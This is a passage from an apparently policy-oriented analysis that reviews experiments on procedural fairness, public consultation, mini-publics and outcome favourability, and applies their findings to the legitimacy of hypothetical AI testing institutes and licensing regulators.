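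Stiglitz tested part of this argument in *The Reasoning State* (2022). Participants took the role of a regulated party or a member of the public and judged how someone else had divided a resource. They were more likely to find the decision satisfactory, fair and honest when the decision-maker had to give a reason for it.

This supports the results from the school experiments in a setting closer to regulation. It is weaker evidence about courts, because the reasons in Stiglitz's experiments represented a whole set of procedures, including notice, participation and a right of appeal. We therefore can't tell from the gain from giving reasons how much an appeal adds. An AI tester whose decisions no court can review might get less credit for the same explanation, particularly from developers' lawyers, who would know that nobody could enforce it.

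### From short stories to real institutions

People in these experiments knew how an agency worked because researchers had just told them. The public would first have to learn how a real institute works. If one person in ten learns that independent experts run an AI testing institute, and perceived legitimacy rises by 0.13 standard deviations among those people, the public average rises by only 0.013. Even paid participants often missed details. Feinstein excluded 23% of the people recruited for his accountability study because they failed at least one attention check.

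The effects may also fade. Participants in the legitimacy experiments took a median of less than three minutes to complete the survey and gave their ratings immediately. Ratings given after a single reading can't show whether an impression lasts for months or holds up after a hostile news story. The impression could also grow stronger if people heard of an institute's independence every time it published a result.

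The legitimacy experiments used an online sample that was younger, richer and better educated than the US population. About 62% had at least a bachelor's degree. Such people may be more impressed by expert qualifications. Feinstein balanced the sample by presidential vote, which protects against a partisan tilt but not against this other possible bias.

The agencies in his experiments are also older and better known than any AI testing institute. People who already have a view of the Environmental Protection Agency may give little weight to a paragraph about its staff. A description of an institute they have never heard of might influence them more, which would make the effects larger for AI. But a new institute has no record to make the description believable. The experiments can't show which of these would matter more.

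Another limit is that participants read about other people's public comments but could not comment themselves. Feinstein acknowledges that taking part could make people feel heard in a way that reading about it does not. *Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) revisits how much the public values participation.

### Explaining a decision when the evidence is dangerous

Openness is unusually difficult for an AI tester. Suppose it discovers that a model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a water system. The full evidence would include the instructions that got the model to help and the plan it produced, and publishing either could enable the attack. But if the tester publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the danger is real or the finding is a mistake or a political favour.

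In the school experiments, people accepted decisions made in private more readily when they got a careful explanation, which is somewhat encouraging. Much of what the public would want to know about a test isn't dangerous to disclose. The table lists what a tester could publish and the closest experimental evidence for each item.

| What to publish | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The level of danger at which the tester will object, set before the test | No direct test |
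| Reasons | The kind of danger found and how far the model exceeded the limit | De Fine Licht and colleagues on schools; Stiglitz on dividing a resource |
| Who decided | The decision-makers' qualifications and who can dismiss them | Part of Feinstein's expertise version |
| Replies to objections | Why the tester rejected a developer's argument | Part of Feinstein's public-comment version |
| Conflicts of interest | Any shares that staff hold in AI companies, and any funding from them | No direct test |

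Of the openness measures, giving reasons for decisions is the best supported. The case for publishing criteria and conflicts of interest depends on procedural justice theory, which says that people look for consistent rules and good motives. Published criteria would have answered part of Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order, because outsiders could have checked whether the government applied the same standard to other companies' models.

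A statement of reasons could be specific without giving an attacker much help. The tester might report that the model completed a prohibited task in 14 of 20 attempts, when the limit was 2, and that two outside specialists repeated the test. The tester could also name the panel that made the decision and confirm that no member owned shares in the developer or its competitors. It would keep the instructions and the model's answers secret.

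Even this much may be too much to publish if the model is already on sale, because attackers would learn which abilities to look for. The tester could then name only a broad category, such as attacks on infrastructure, and publish more once the developer has fixed the problem. The tester can say more before release, when few outsiders can use the model. But the explanation gets vaguer as the danger grows. The school experiments tested careful explanations, so they can't show that people would accept "for security reasons" instead.

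Developers and the public need different explanations. A developer already has the model and can usually receive the evidence in confidence, so the need to keep that evidence from the public does not justify giving the developer only a verbal account. The developer's customers have to rely on the published summary. A tester that gave the developer a full written report and the public a short one would be as open with each as safety allowed.

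The tester also has to prepare for leaks. It could announce from the start what kind of evidence it is withholding and for how long, so that a later leak reveals less that is new. Mackeviciute's results make this look sensible, although the thesis compared voluntary disclosure with leaks and did not test advance warnings. The public may care even if the subject is highly technical. Juhl and Hilpert (2019) point out in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* that talks on a highly technical trade agreement between the EU and the US set off mass protests among people from very different backgrounds.

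Secrecy also makes it easier to pacify people with a procedure that only looks fair, because the public can't check whether a tester's description of the hidden evidence is misleading. A judge, or a panel of outside experts with security clearance, could read the evidence and state publicly whether it supports the decision. That would give the tester a reason to be honest, even if it didn't make the public more trusting.

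## Experiments on giving the public a say in rules

When a US agency invites comments on a draft rule, most come from companies and organized groups, which have the resources to follow its work. That may help explain why public comment raised perceived legitimacy so little in Feinstein's experiments. Feinstein and Walters tested whether stronger forms of consultation raise it more, in two experiments with more than 5,800 Americans, half of them Trump voters in 2024 and half Harris voters.

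Researchers ran these experiments to gather evidence on a disputed question, whether the public cares about procedure at all. Nicholas Bagley argues that lawyers project their own worries onto people who have never heard of notice-and-comment, and that the delays these procedures cause stop agencies from doing their jobs. The "abundance" movement, which blames slow procedures for shortages of housing and clean energy, makes a similar case. An AI regulator faces the same choice between consulting widely and acting quickly, and it has less time.

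### One rule, nine procedures

In the first experiment, 4,050 people read that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air travel, was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Older pilots would ease a shortage but might be more likely to fall ill while flying. In the control version, the agency simply wrote the policy and published it. The other eight versions used these procedures, alone or in combination:

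- Plain comment: the agency invited anyone interested to comment on its draft.
- Balanced comment: the agency also contacted groups that might not respond to an open invitation, and waited until it had a varied set of comments.
- Public advocate: an official whose job is to represent the general public submitted a comment.
- Stakeholder deliberation: airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers reviewed the evidence with a mediator, and the agency adopted any proposal they agreed on.
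- Mini-public: a group of ordinary people reviewed the evidence and voted, and the agency considered their views.

Participants then rated the agency from 1 to 7 on eight questions about matters such as its legitimacy, fairness and trustworthiness. The table shows the average across all eight.

| Procedure | Average rating | Gain over control | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.42 | – | – |
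| Plain comment | 4.57 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Public advocate | 4.75 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Mini-public | 4.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Public advocate and comment | 4.78 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mini-public and comment | 4.82 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced comment | 4.88 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Stakeholder deliberation | 4.88 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Stakeholder deliberation and comment | 5.05 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Every procedure did better than the control, though the gain from plain comment could be due to chance. Stakeholder deliberation followed by comment had about four times the effect of plain comment. Harris voters responded to the combination somewhat more strongly than Trump voters (0.75 points versus 0.50), but the two groups otherwise gave similar answers.

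The wording of the stories may account for some of these differences. In the plain-comment version, nobody promised to read the comments. In the versions that combined comment with another procedure, the agency carefully considered the comments and replied in writing to the significant ones. The extra gain from adding comment to stakeholder deliberation may come from those replies. The control version was only two sentences long, which could have made the agency seem careless. But length can't explain all the differences, because the public-advocate version was as short as the plain-comment one and had twice the effect.

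The mini-public, a panel of ordinary people, raised ratings of how legitimate the agency's decision-making process was by only 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Plain comment had no clear effect on those ratings either. The mini-public raised ratings of how responsive the agency seemed "to people like you" by much more. A similar panel might therefore make an AI regulator seem more responsive without making its process seem more legitimate.

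Participants also said how their opinion of an airline would change if it disagreed with the final rule and decided not to comply, which comes closer to measuring cooperation. They judged the airline more harshly after reading about any of the eight procedures, including plain comment. An AI developer that defied a rule might likewise lose more goodwill among its customers if the regulator had consulted widely. This doesn't show that the developer would be more likely to obey. Researchers have tested that kind of question in a field trial with firms in Vietnam.

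Ordinary public comment may be worth keeping even if it adds little to legitimacy. Feinstein and Walters report that Ruder and Woods found an agency could lose legitimacy by openly skipping the usual procedure. An AI regulator that skipped public comment to save time would run that risk.

Negotiated rulemaking is a real-world form of stakeholder deliberation in which a committee of affected groups tries to agree on the text of a rule before the agency publishes a draft. US agencies use it less now than they did in the 1990s. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein argue that taking part makes people see the process as more legitimate, whether or not they like the result. But Cary Coglianese found that opponents challenge negotiated rules in court about as often as other rules. If AI developers responded the same way, joining such a committee might improve their opinion of a regulator without making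 them less likely to sue it.

### How long people will wait

In the second experiment, 1,800 people each saw six pairs of procedures for making the same pilot rule and chose one from each pair. The procedures differed in who wrote the first draft, how the agency took comments, whether there was a public advocate, and how much time the process added. Feinstein and Walters took the delays from the record of real FAA rules. The delays ranged from 4 to 102 months, with a median of 25.

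The table gives the marginal mean for each option.

| Feature | Option | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Agency staff | 40.3% |
| | Mini-public | 48.0% |
| | Stakeholders | 61.5% |
| Comments | None | 38.6% |
| | Plain | 51.5% |
| | Balanced | 59.9% |
| Public advocate | No | 46.9% |
| | Yes | 53.1% |
| Added delay | 4 months | 56.8% |
| | 9 months | 55.9% |
| | 12 months | 56.0% |
| | 18 months | 55.0% |
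| | 25 months | 49.6% |
| | 51 months | 40.7% |
| | 102 months | 35.3% |

Stakeholders were again more popular than a mini-public. In the first experiment, that could have been because the agency adopted whatever the stakeholders agreed on but only considered the mini-public's views. In this experiment, the agency based its draft on the group's conclusions in both cases, so a difference in power can't be the main reason. People may have preferred a group that already knew about aviation, which would fit Feinstein's finding that expertise makes an agency's decisions seem more legitimate.

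The marginal means also show roughly how much delay people would accept in return for a say. Having stakeholders instead of agency staff write the draft raises a procedure's marginal mean by 61.5 − 40.3 = 21.2 points, while lengthening the delay from 4 months to 102 lowers it by 56.8 − 35.3 = 21.5 points. With everything else the same, people should therefore choose a procedure with a stakeholder draft and a 102-month delay over one with a staff draft and a 4-month delay about half the time (50 + 21.2 − 21.5 = 49.7%).

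The next table applies this method to the other features, assuming that support falls in a straight line between the delays tested in the experiment. The last column shows how long the delay could become, starting from 4 months, before it cancelled the feature's benefit.

| Change | Benefit | Delay that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced comment instead of none | 21.3 points | About 100 months |
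| Stakeholder draft instead of staff draft | 21.2 points | About 100 months |
| Plain comment instead of none | 12.9 points | About 42 months |
| Mini-public draft instead of staff draft | 7.7 points | About 26 months |
| Public advocate instead of none | 6.2 points | About 24 months |

This calculation assumes that the effects add, so that a long delay subtracts the same number of points whoever writes the draft. Feinstein and Walters checked this assumption by directly estimating the effects of combinations of procedure and delay. The mini-public and the public advocate lost their advantage at about 25 months, close to the figures in the table. The advantage of stakeholder drafting disappeared somewhere between 51 and 102 months, so 100 months is probably too high. Plain comment kept its advantage up to about 51 months. Balanced comment still had one at 102 months, although Trump voters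 seemed to become indifferent at about 51.

Support fell by less than two points as the delay rose from 4 to 18 months, and the decline became statistically significant only at 25 months. This tolerance for delay is evidence against Bagley's view that the public has no interest in procedure. But these participants lost nothing by waiting, and a pilot about to turn 65 might have been much less patient.

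### Consultation when models change within months

OpenAI opened a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released the model generally 13 days later. If a regulator had begun a 25-month process the day the preview opened, it would have finished in late July 2028. Even a 4-month consultation would have ended more than three months after the general release. A rule about one model could easily arrive after the developer had replaced that model.

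The FAA experiment may also overstate how patient people would be about AI. Pilots still had to retire at 65 while the agency consulted, so an existing safety rule stayed in force. If no rule covers a dangerous ability of an AI model, a long consultation leaves the public unprotected. If developers need permission to release a model, the consultation delays the release instead. Many Americans think AI is developing too quickly, so they might tolerate a delayed release much better than a delayed safety rule, while a developer would prefer the reverse.

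A regulator could avoid part of this problem by consulting the public on its general standards in advance, then applying them quickly to each model. For example, a mini-public could spend several months considering how much risk of misuse is acceptable in return for faster medical research. Testers would then need only days or weeks to check a new model against the standard. The public's advice would also stay useful longer if it concerned acceptable risks rather than scores on a particular test, which may soon be out of date. Feinstein and Walters asked about consultation on a single rule, so their results can't show whether people would credit a regulator for consulting on its standards a year earlier.

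### When a panel's advice is followed or ignored

Participants in the FAA experiments never learned what the agency decided. A regulator also needs to know whether consultation helps people accept a decision they dislike. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this on 1,309 people in Ireland. They asked each person whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then described a decision that went against that person's answer. In some versions, the decision was made by parliament or a referendum without a mini-public. In others, a mini-public first made a recommendation, which parliament or the referendum then followed or rejected.

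*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Participants read newspaper-style articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some articles, 50 randomly chosen citizens heard from experts and recommended two measures, such as new bicycle lanes. The government then adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison article, the government decided after internal discussion, with no mention of a panel.

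The table shows how a mini-public changed average ratings compared with a decision made without one. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| Experiment | What happened to the advice | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, scale of 0–10 | Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Ireland, scale of 0–10 | Overturned | +0.45 | +0.14* |
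| Flanders, scale of 1–7 | Followed | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Flanders, scale of 1–7 | Ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 |

In both countries, people responded well to a mini-public when the authorities followed its advice. In the Irish experiment, the final decision always went against what the participant wanted. When that decision followed the panel's advice, the panel had also recommended against the participant's preference, so people weren't just rewarding it for agreeing with them. Acceptance rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and mini-publics helped most among people who distrusted politicians.

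The two experiments found different effects when the authorities rejected the advice. In Ireland, people still thought the process somewhat fairer than one with no panel. In Flanders, people thought it less fair, were less willing to accept the decision, and trusted the government slightly less.

The comparison groups may explain some of the difference. Germann and colleagues told all their participants that the government could refer the question to a mini-public. Participants whose story didn't include one may have rated the process lower because nobody had consulted citizens, which would make even a process that overruled its panel look good by comparison. The Flemish comparison article gave readers no reason to expect a panel. Irish voters had also seen governments act on some recommendations from real mini-publics but not others, so a rejection may have surprised them less. Most people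 don't expect an AI regulator to convene a panel, so the Flemish comparison is the closer match and its warning is worth taking seriously.

Governments often follow only part of a panel's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. In a Spanish study of 39 cases of citizen participation more generally, governments carried out all the recommendations in about 10% of cases, some in about 80% and none in about 10%. The French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and changed another 37%, according to Germann and colleagues.

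When the Flemish government adopted only one of the panel's two measures, ratings were 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without a panel, depending on the question. The result is tentative because Van Dijk and Lefevere had no firm prediction for this case.

Combining these figures shows roughly whether an average mini-public would make decisions seem fairer. At the OECD's rates, the expected effect is (0.4 × 0.64) − (0.5 × 0.15 to 0.32) − (0.1 × 0.64), a gain of 0.03 to 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. At the Spanish rates, it is a loss of 0.12 to 0.26 points. The calculation treats all partial adoption as alike, but it suggests that a regulator should hold a mini-public only if it expects to follow most of the advice.

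### How consultation backfires

Asking people for their views raises their expectations, and a decision-maker who then ignores those views can seem insincere. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse showed this with a money game, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe. One player decided how to split $20 with another and always kept $17. Recipients who had been able to speak to the decider beforehand thought the decider less fair, and were less satisfied, than recipients who had not.

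In Lind's experiment, by contrast, people valued speaking even when it was too late to affect the decision. The results may differ because the decision-maker in Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment had an obvious selfish motive. If so, asking for public input is riskier for AI companies than for government regulators, because a company that asks for views on a release and then goes ahead profits from the decision.

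Rejecting the public's recommendations probably harms perceived legitimacy more when the government doesn't explain why. Feinstein and Walters cite a 2025 experiment by Ine Goovaerts, Jenny de Fine Licht and Sofie Marien, who found that perceived legitimacy falls when a government disregards a mini-public, but that giving reasons makes up for part of the loss. An AI regulator could reply to each recommendation in writing and cite the evidence for any disagreement.

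Making a panel's advice binding would prevent a regulator from rejecting it, but few people want that. Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports on conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People found such panels, called mini-publics, moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power of their own. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large panel or a large majority for its recommendations. People who distrusted politicians but trusted other citizens to make decisions were more supportive of stronger panels. A regulator therefore has to keep the final decision and still show that the advice counts. It could promise in advance to adopt any recommendation with, say, 80% support unless it publishes a reason not to.

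A one-sided panel can also remove the benefit of consulting the public. In another Irish experiment on basic income, with 1,308 people, a mini-public that closely matched the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations, even though the decision again went against every participant. The gain fell by about half when the panel had 5 percentage points too many people from the opposing side of the debate, and it disappeared at 20 points. Too many university graduates also reduced the gain, but even a large excess did not eliminate it.

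Small imbalances like these are hard to avoid. Only 3% of the people invited to the G1000, a Belgian mini-public, agreed to take part, and those who accept such invitations tend to be more educated and more interested in politics. A panel on AI might attract enthusiasts and people who fear the technology, but few people in between. Its organizers could ask about attitudes to AI when they select members and publish the results. In an experiment about a climate assembly in Luxembourg, people who had been neutral or opposed to mini-publics became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups like theirs. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien similarly report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a panel more when they see its members as "people like them".

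Balance matters in consultations with organized groups too. Jan Beyers and Sarah Arras ran a survey experiment in Belgium on environmental regulation, which is closer to AI oversight than basic income or bicycle lanes are. According to Feinstein and Walters, consulting stakeholders made people more willing to accept both the process and the decision, but perceived legitimacy depended on how balanced the participation was. An AI regulator that heard only from the largest developers could therefore expect little benefit. AI regulators would also struggle to find an equivalent of the passengers on the FAA's panel, because many people affected by AI don't use it and have no organization to speak for them.

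### Consultations that few people hear about

The public may at first distrust even a well-designed panel. Most of the evidence on mini-publics comes from northern and western Europe, where experiments usually describe an imaginary panel in neutral terms. Kristinn Már and John Gastil studied voters' opinions of real panels that review ballot measures in three US states and, according to Feinstein and Walters, found that voters largely considered them untrustworthy. This is a reason for caution about Feinstein and Walters' own results. Two-thirds of the participants in their first experiment were college graduates, and everyone read a favourable description.

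A panel may also need more time than the public thinks reasonable. In a Finnish conjoint experiment, people turned against participation procedures with more than five meetings. Ordinary people would have a lot to learn before they could advise on tests for dangerous AI abilities, so a regulator might have to choose between keeping the panel short enough for the public to accept and giving its members enough time to understand the subject.

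Consultation can't change the minds of people who never hear about it. In a study of local government in Finland, Maija Jäske identified awareness of the chance to participate as critical to whether that chance increases legitimacy. Stakeholder deliberation with comment raised ratings by 0.5 standard deviations among people who had just read about it. For the public's average rating to rise by 0.1 standard deviations, one person in five would have to hear about the consultation and react just as strongly.

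Citizens' assemblies can become widely known. According to a survey cited by Germann and colleagues, about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the Citizens' Assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and around half could identify basic features such as random selection. But that assembly dealt with abortion and received wide media coverage, so a consultation on standards for testing AI would probably attract much less attention.

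Feinstein and Walters reply that a procedure becomes important to people when a decision affects them. Someone who has never thought about notice-and-comment may look for it after a new rule hurts them. This is plausible for the customers of a blocked AI model, especially businesses that depend on it. They would look for evidence that the regulator had heard from people like them before it decided, and a consultation held afterward would not provide that.

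## Experiments that weigh a fair process against a welcome outcome

A business that loses access to an AI model may reject the regulator's decision even after learning that the regulator listened to firms like it. Procedural justice theory predicts that fair treatment will make such a loss much easier to accept. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) challenged that prediction in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, using 28 experiments in Sweden. They concluded that democratic governments can do little to make people accept a policy by changing how they decide on it, because people care far more about whether they get what they want.

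### Actual procedure and perceived fairness

The argument depends on distinguishing the procedure an authority sets up from how fair people think it is. An AI regulator can hold a hearing, but it can't make a developer think the hearing was fair. Researchers often blur this distinction by writing "procedure" when they mean people's opinion of the procedure. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that described experiments with actual procedures. Only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

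Their own model has four causal links:

- A: the actual procedure affects how fair people think the process was.
- B: perceived fairness affects whether people accept the decision.
- C: getting the preferred outcome makes the process seem fairer.
- D: getting the preferred outcome also makes people accept the decision directly.

Most earlier research studied A or B. Link C can create a correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance even when the procedure has no effect. Suppose a regulator approves one developer's model and blocks another's after identical hearings. The first developer calls its hearing fair and accepts the decision, while the second does neither. A survey of the two would suggest that fair hearings lead to acceptance, although the hearings didn't differ.

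People can prefer an outcome for unselfish reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues give the example of people who oppose a congestion tax because they think it hurts poor drivers most. Someone who will never use an AI model might likewise want it released because it could speed up medical research.

One experiment illustrates how the links combine. The researchers recruited 312 adults among travellers at Gothenburg's central station and asked them to imagine a decision on banning religious symbols in local schools. Either expert administrators or citizens voting in a referendum made the decision. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the effects on acceptance were:

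- Referendum instead of experts: (0.285 × 0.378) − 0.011 = 0.097
- Preferred outcome instead of the other: (0.196 × 0.378) + 0.323 = 0.397

The first line multiplies A by B and adds the procedure's direct effect, which is negligible. The second multiplies C by B and adds D. On the participants' seven-point scale, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points and the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4.

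### Stories, classrooms and a national sample

Of the 27 main experiments, 18 used vignettes like this one. Participants stated their preference, read who had made the decision and what it was, then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

The other nine took place in high schools and had real stakes for the pupils. The researchers gave the classes an average of about $290 each, to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders. They randomly assigned each class a way of deciding, such as a direct vote, elected representatives or an expert.

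The last experiment tested whether the results held among 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel. Participants read that either the local council or a referendum had decided whether to ban begging, which was being debated in Swedish politics at the time. The table shows the effects on acceptance, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows are simple averages of the published estimates.

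| Experiments | Effect of procedure | Effect of preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18 vignette experiments | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 9 classroom experiments | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| National sample | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Getting their preferred outcome clearly raised people's acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while a better procedure did so in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong, but across their own estimates it is more than seven times as strong on average. The 27 results are not fully independent, because they come from 12 datasets and some share participants.

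Many of the procedures in these experiments were also more drastic than an AI regulator is likely to try. Esaiasson and colleagues think a direct vote is probably the most effective way for a government to gain acceptance, but few governments can use it often. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected representatives decided.

Two of the classroom experiments resemble regulation more closely than the others. In one, an expert decided what to do with the money, and only some classes could discuss the options first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by only 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the other, the experimenters made some classes vote again after the experimenters' favoured option lost. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in the classes where they didn't interfere. An AI regulator might therefore lose more acceptance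 by visibly favouring one side than it would gain by adding a hearing. That comparison is tentative, since the two experiments involved only 118 and 210 pupils.

All these results concern what people said they were willing to do. Most participants were aged 16 to 19, though the adults gave similar answers.

### Judging a process by its result

Across the 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by an average of 0.23, almost twice the effect of the procedure (0.12). If a regulator asks people whether its process was fair, their answers will therefore depend a good deal on whether they liked the decision.

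Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports similar results from two survey experiments on the general population. The experiments varied how much influence people had over a decision and whether it went their way. People found the decision much more acceptable when they got what they wanted, but having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen sees this as support for the "stealth democracy" argument that citizens want as little involvement in political decisions as possible.

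Esaiasson and Öhberg (2020), in *The moment you decide, you divide*, gave Swedish politicians and citizens parallel stories about a controversial policy decision, varying the outcome and how fair the process was. Both groups thought the process fairer when they liked the decision. This bias was stronger among politicians because they were more engaged with policy.

If the same is true of AI, the people who follow a regulator most closely may be the worst judges of its fairness. A developer's policy team and a group campaigning against the developer's model both care a great deal about the result, so either could sincerely call a fair process rigged.

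### What losers gain from taking part

Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers have expected too much of fair procedures. No procedure will make losers as content as winners, so it is more useful to compare losers who had a say with losers who didn't. They combined three experiments of their own in the Netherlands with nine of the Swedish data sets, with 5,352 participants in total. In all 12 experiments, people thought a participatory process was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the outcome was unfavourable.

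In the Dutch experiments, participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality. Either the mayor and councillors decided alone, or they followed the majority view of 40 residents chosen by lottery. The table shows perceived fairness on a scale from 0 to 1, from Werner and Marien's appendix.

| Decision | Participants | Preferred outcome | Participation | Participation, losers only |
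|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a centre for asylum seekers | 796 Dutch adults | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Paying for more police or more school support | 760 Dutch adults | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cutting police or school support | 915 Dutch adults | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Banning begging | 1,001 Swedish adults | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Participation mattered most when people didn't much mind losing. When those who wanted more police lost, they still got extra help for schoolchildren, so the outcome hardly affected their view of the process. Blocking an AI model is more like banning begging, because one side gets nothing it wanted.

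Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness, while Esaiasson and colleagues emphasized acceptance. The two results are compatible. The last row of the table comes from the same national sample in which a referendum barely changed overall acceptance of the decision.

The reply is stronger if legitimacy concerns the authority and not the single decision. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, applied the Swedish model to 939 people in Portugal but asked how satisfied they were with the city council. The participants read that a mayor had chosen to spend money on access for disabled people instead of restoring old buildings. The effect of fair procedure on satisfaction was about twice that of the preferred outcome:

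| Fair version | Unfair version | Effect of fair version | Effect of preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens spoke at a public meeting | Closed meeting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mayor consulted independent experts | Mayor consulted party colleagues | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| City published documents before deciding | City released them afterwards, on request | 0.48 | 0.20 |

These are standardized effects, so they aren't directly comparable with the Swedish figures. The experiment's design also favoured procedure, because it compared good practice with bad and asked people to choose between two worthy projects. The participants were volunteers contacted through social networks and email. Still, a developer's opinion of a regulator may be easier to improve than its opinion of a refusal.

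*Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?* (Brummel and de Blok, 2024) reports a vignette experiment with a representative sample of 1,574 Dutch citizens, who saw government organizations as more legitimate when the organizations were accountable to citizens. Being accountable to citizens is different from letting them take part in a decision, so this finding supports Werner and Marien only indirectly.

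### One loss and many losses

Defenders of procedure also argue that its effects shouldn't be judged by a single decision. In a democracy, people accept losing because they expect to win at other times. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* attributes this idea to the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who thinks democracy is secure when losers want only to try again under the same rules. A comparison of 35 elections in 30 countries, described by ScienceBlog, fits this argument: voters on the losing side became much less satisfied with how democracy was working, but their commitment to its basic rules hardly changed. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedure might build trust in authorities over time, even if it does little to make people accept any one decision.

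Repeated losses may weaken that patience. In an Irish experiment in 2019, 2,146 people voted in three mock referendums, and the researchers randomly decided whether each person won or lost. People who lost the first vote rated their acceptance 1.79 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who won it, and acceptance fell further with each additional loss. One or two losses had no detectable effect on trust in politicians and institutions or on satisfaction with democracy. After three losses, both were slightly lower than among people who had won every time.

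An AI developer that gets eight of its ten models approved has a good reason to tolerate the two refusals. But if a regulator approves almost every model, people who want frontier models held back lose almost every time, however carefully it listens to them. They may eventually see the regulator's hearings as part of the problem, which would hurt the regulator because they are the people most inclined to support strict oversight.

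### A refused licence

Suppose a licensing body refuses to let a developer release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A security firm wanted to use the model to protect its customers, and a hospital manager who feared attacks wanted it held back.

The average effects from the 27 Swedish experiments give a rough idea of how each would react. Assume that, after a poor process, the security firm would rate both the fairness of the process and its own acceptance of the decision at 3 out of 7. Adding the effects of a better procedure and a preferred outcome gives the other figures.

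| | Poor process | Fair process |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm: perceived fairness | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Hospital manager: perceived fairness | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Security firm: acceptance | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Hospital manager: acceptance | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The manager rates a poor process as fairer than the firm rates a good one. A regulator that wants to know whether its hearings have improved should therefore compare losers' ratings with those of earlier losers, and winners' ratings with those of earlier winners. If it compares everyone's average rating from one year to the next, it could mistake a run of popular decisions for better procedure.

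The fair process closes only about an eighth of the gap in acceptance between the firm and the manager. It could still help in ways these ratings don't measure. The firm might point out at a hearing that the testers had misread a result, which could change the decision. The licensing body could also tell the firm what it must fix before reapplying, so that the firm faces a delay instead of a permanent loss.

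How much a fair process softens the refusal may also depend on whether the firm already trusts the licensing body. In organizational psychology, Brockner's *High procedural fairness* cites more than 40 studies in which fair procedure affected people's support more when the outcome was bad. Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues found this pattern when people trusted the authority. When trust was low, people instead reacted especially well to fair procedure combined with a good outcome. Fair procedure might therefore do little to help a new or distrusted AI regulator when it refuses a licence.

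The developer's reaction could influence its customers too. *S.I. 6 Effects on losers* reports that, in a survey experiment on political decisions, people who disliked a decision rated it 0.35 points fairer after reading a "good loser" message, in which a politician on the losing side accepted the result. A politician who only complained made no clear difference. If the developer says publicly that the refusal was wrong but the licensing body had the right to make it, the security firm may become a little less hostile.

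The hospital manager already accepts the refusal, so a fair process gains the licensing body little for now. It helps more later, when the body approves a model that the manager fears. The manager then has some reason to think the approval was honest, having seen the body reject weak arguments from both sides. If the body had refused a licence without hearing the developer, the manager might conclude that it gives in to whoever applies the most pressure.

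Based on these figures, a licensing body might also be tempted to refuse every application, whether or not the models are dangerous. If most people want powerful models held back, refusing them all could gain the body more acceptance than improving its procedures would.

### When nobody sees the harm

The security firm can see what it lost, but the hospital manager can't tell whether the refusal prevented anything. Even if criminals would have used the model to shut down the hospital, the manager sees only an ordinary working day, the same as if the model had been harmless.

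This doesn't weaken the outcome effect in the Swedish experiments, which depended on whether people got the decision they wanted, because everyone knows that the licensing body refused. But the firm has no evidence that might change its mind about the refusal. After a road closure, drivers can see whether traffic improves, whereas the firm may go on thinking that it lost the model for nothing.

People with no strong preference about the outcome may use the procedure as a shortcut for judging a decision. The Swedish experiments don't test this, because participants were asked to choose a side before learning the decision.

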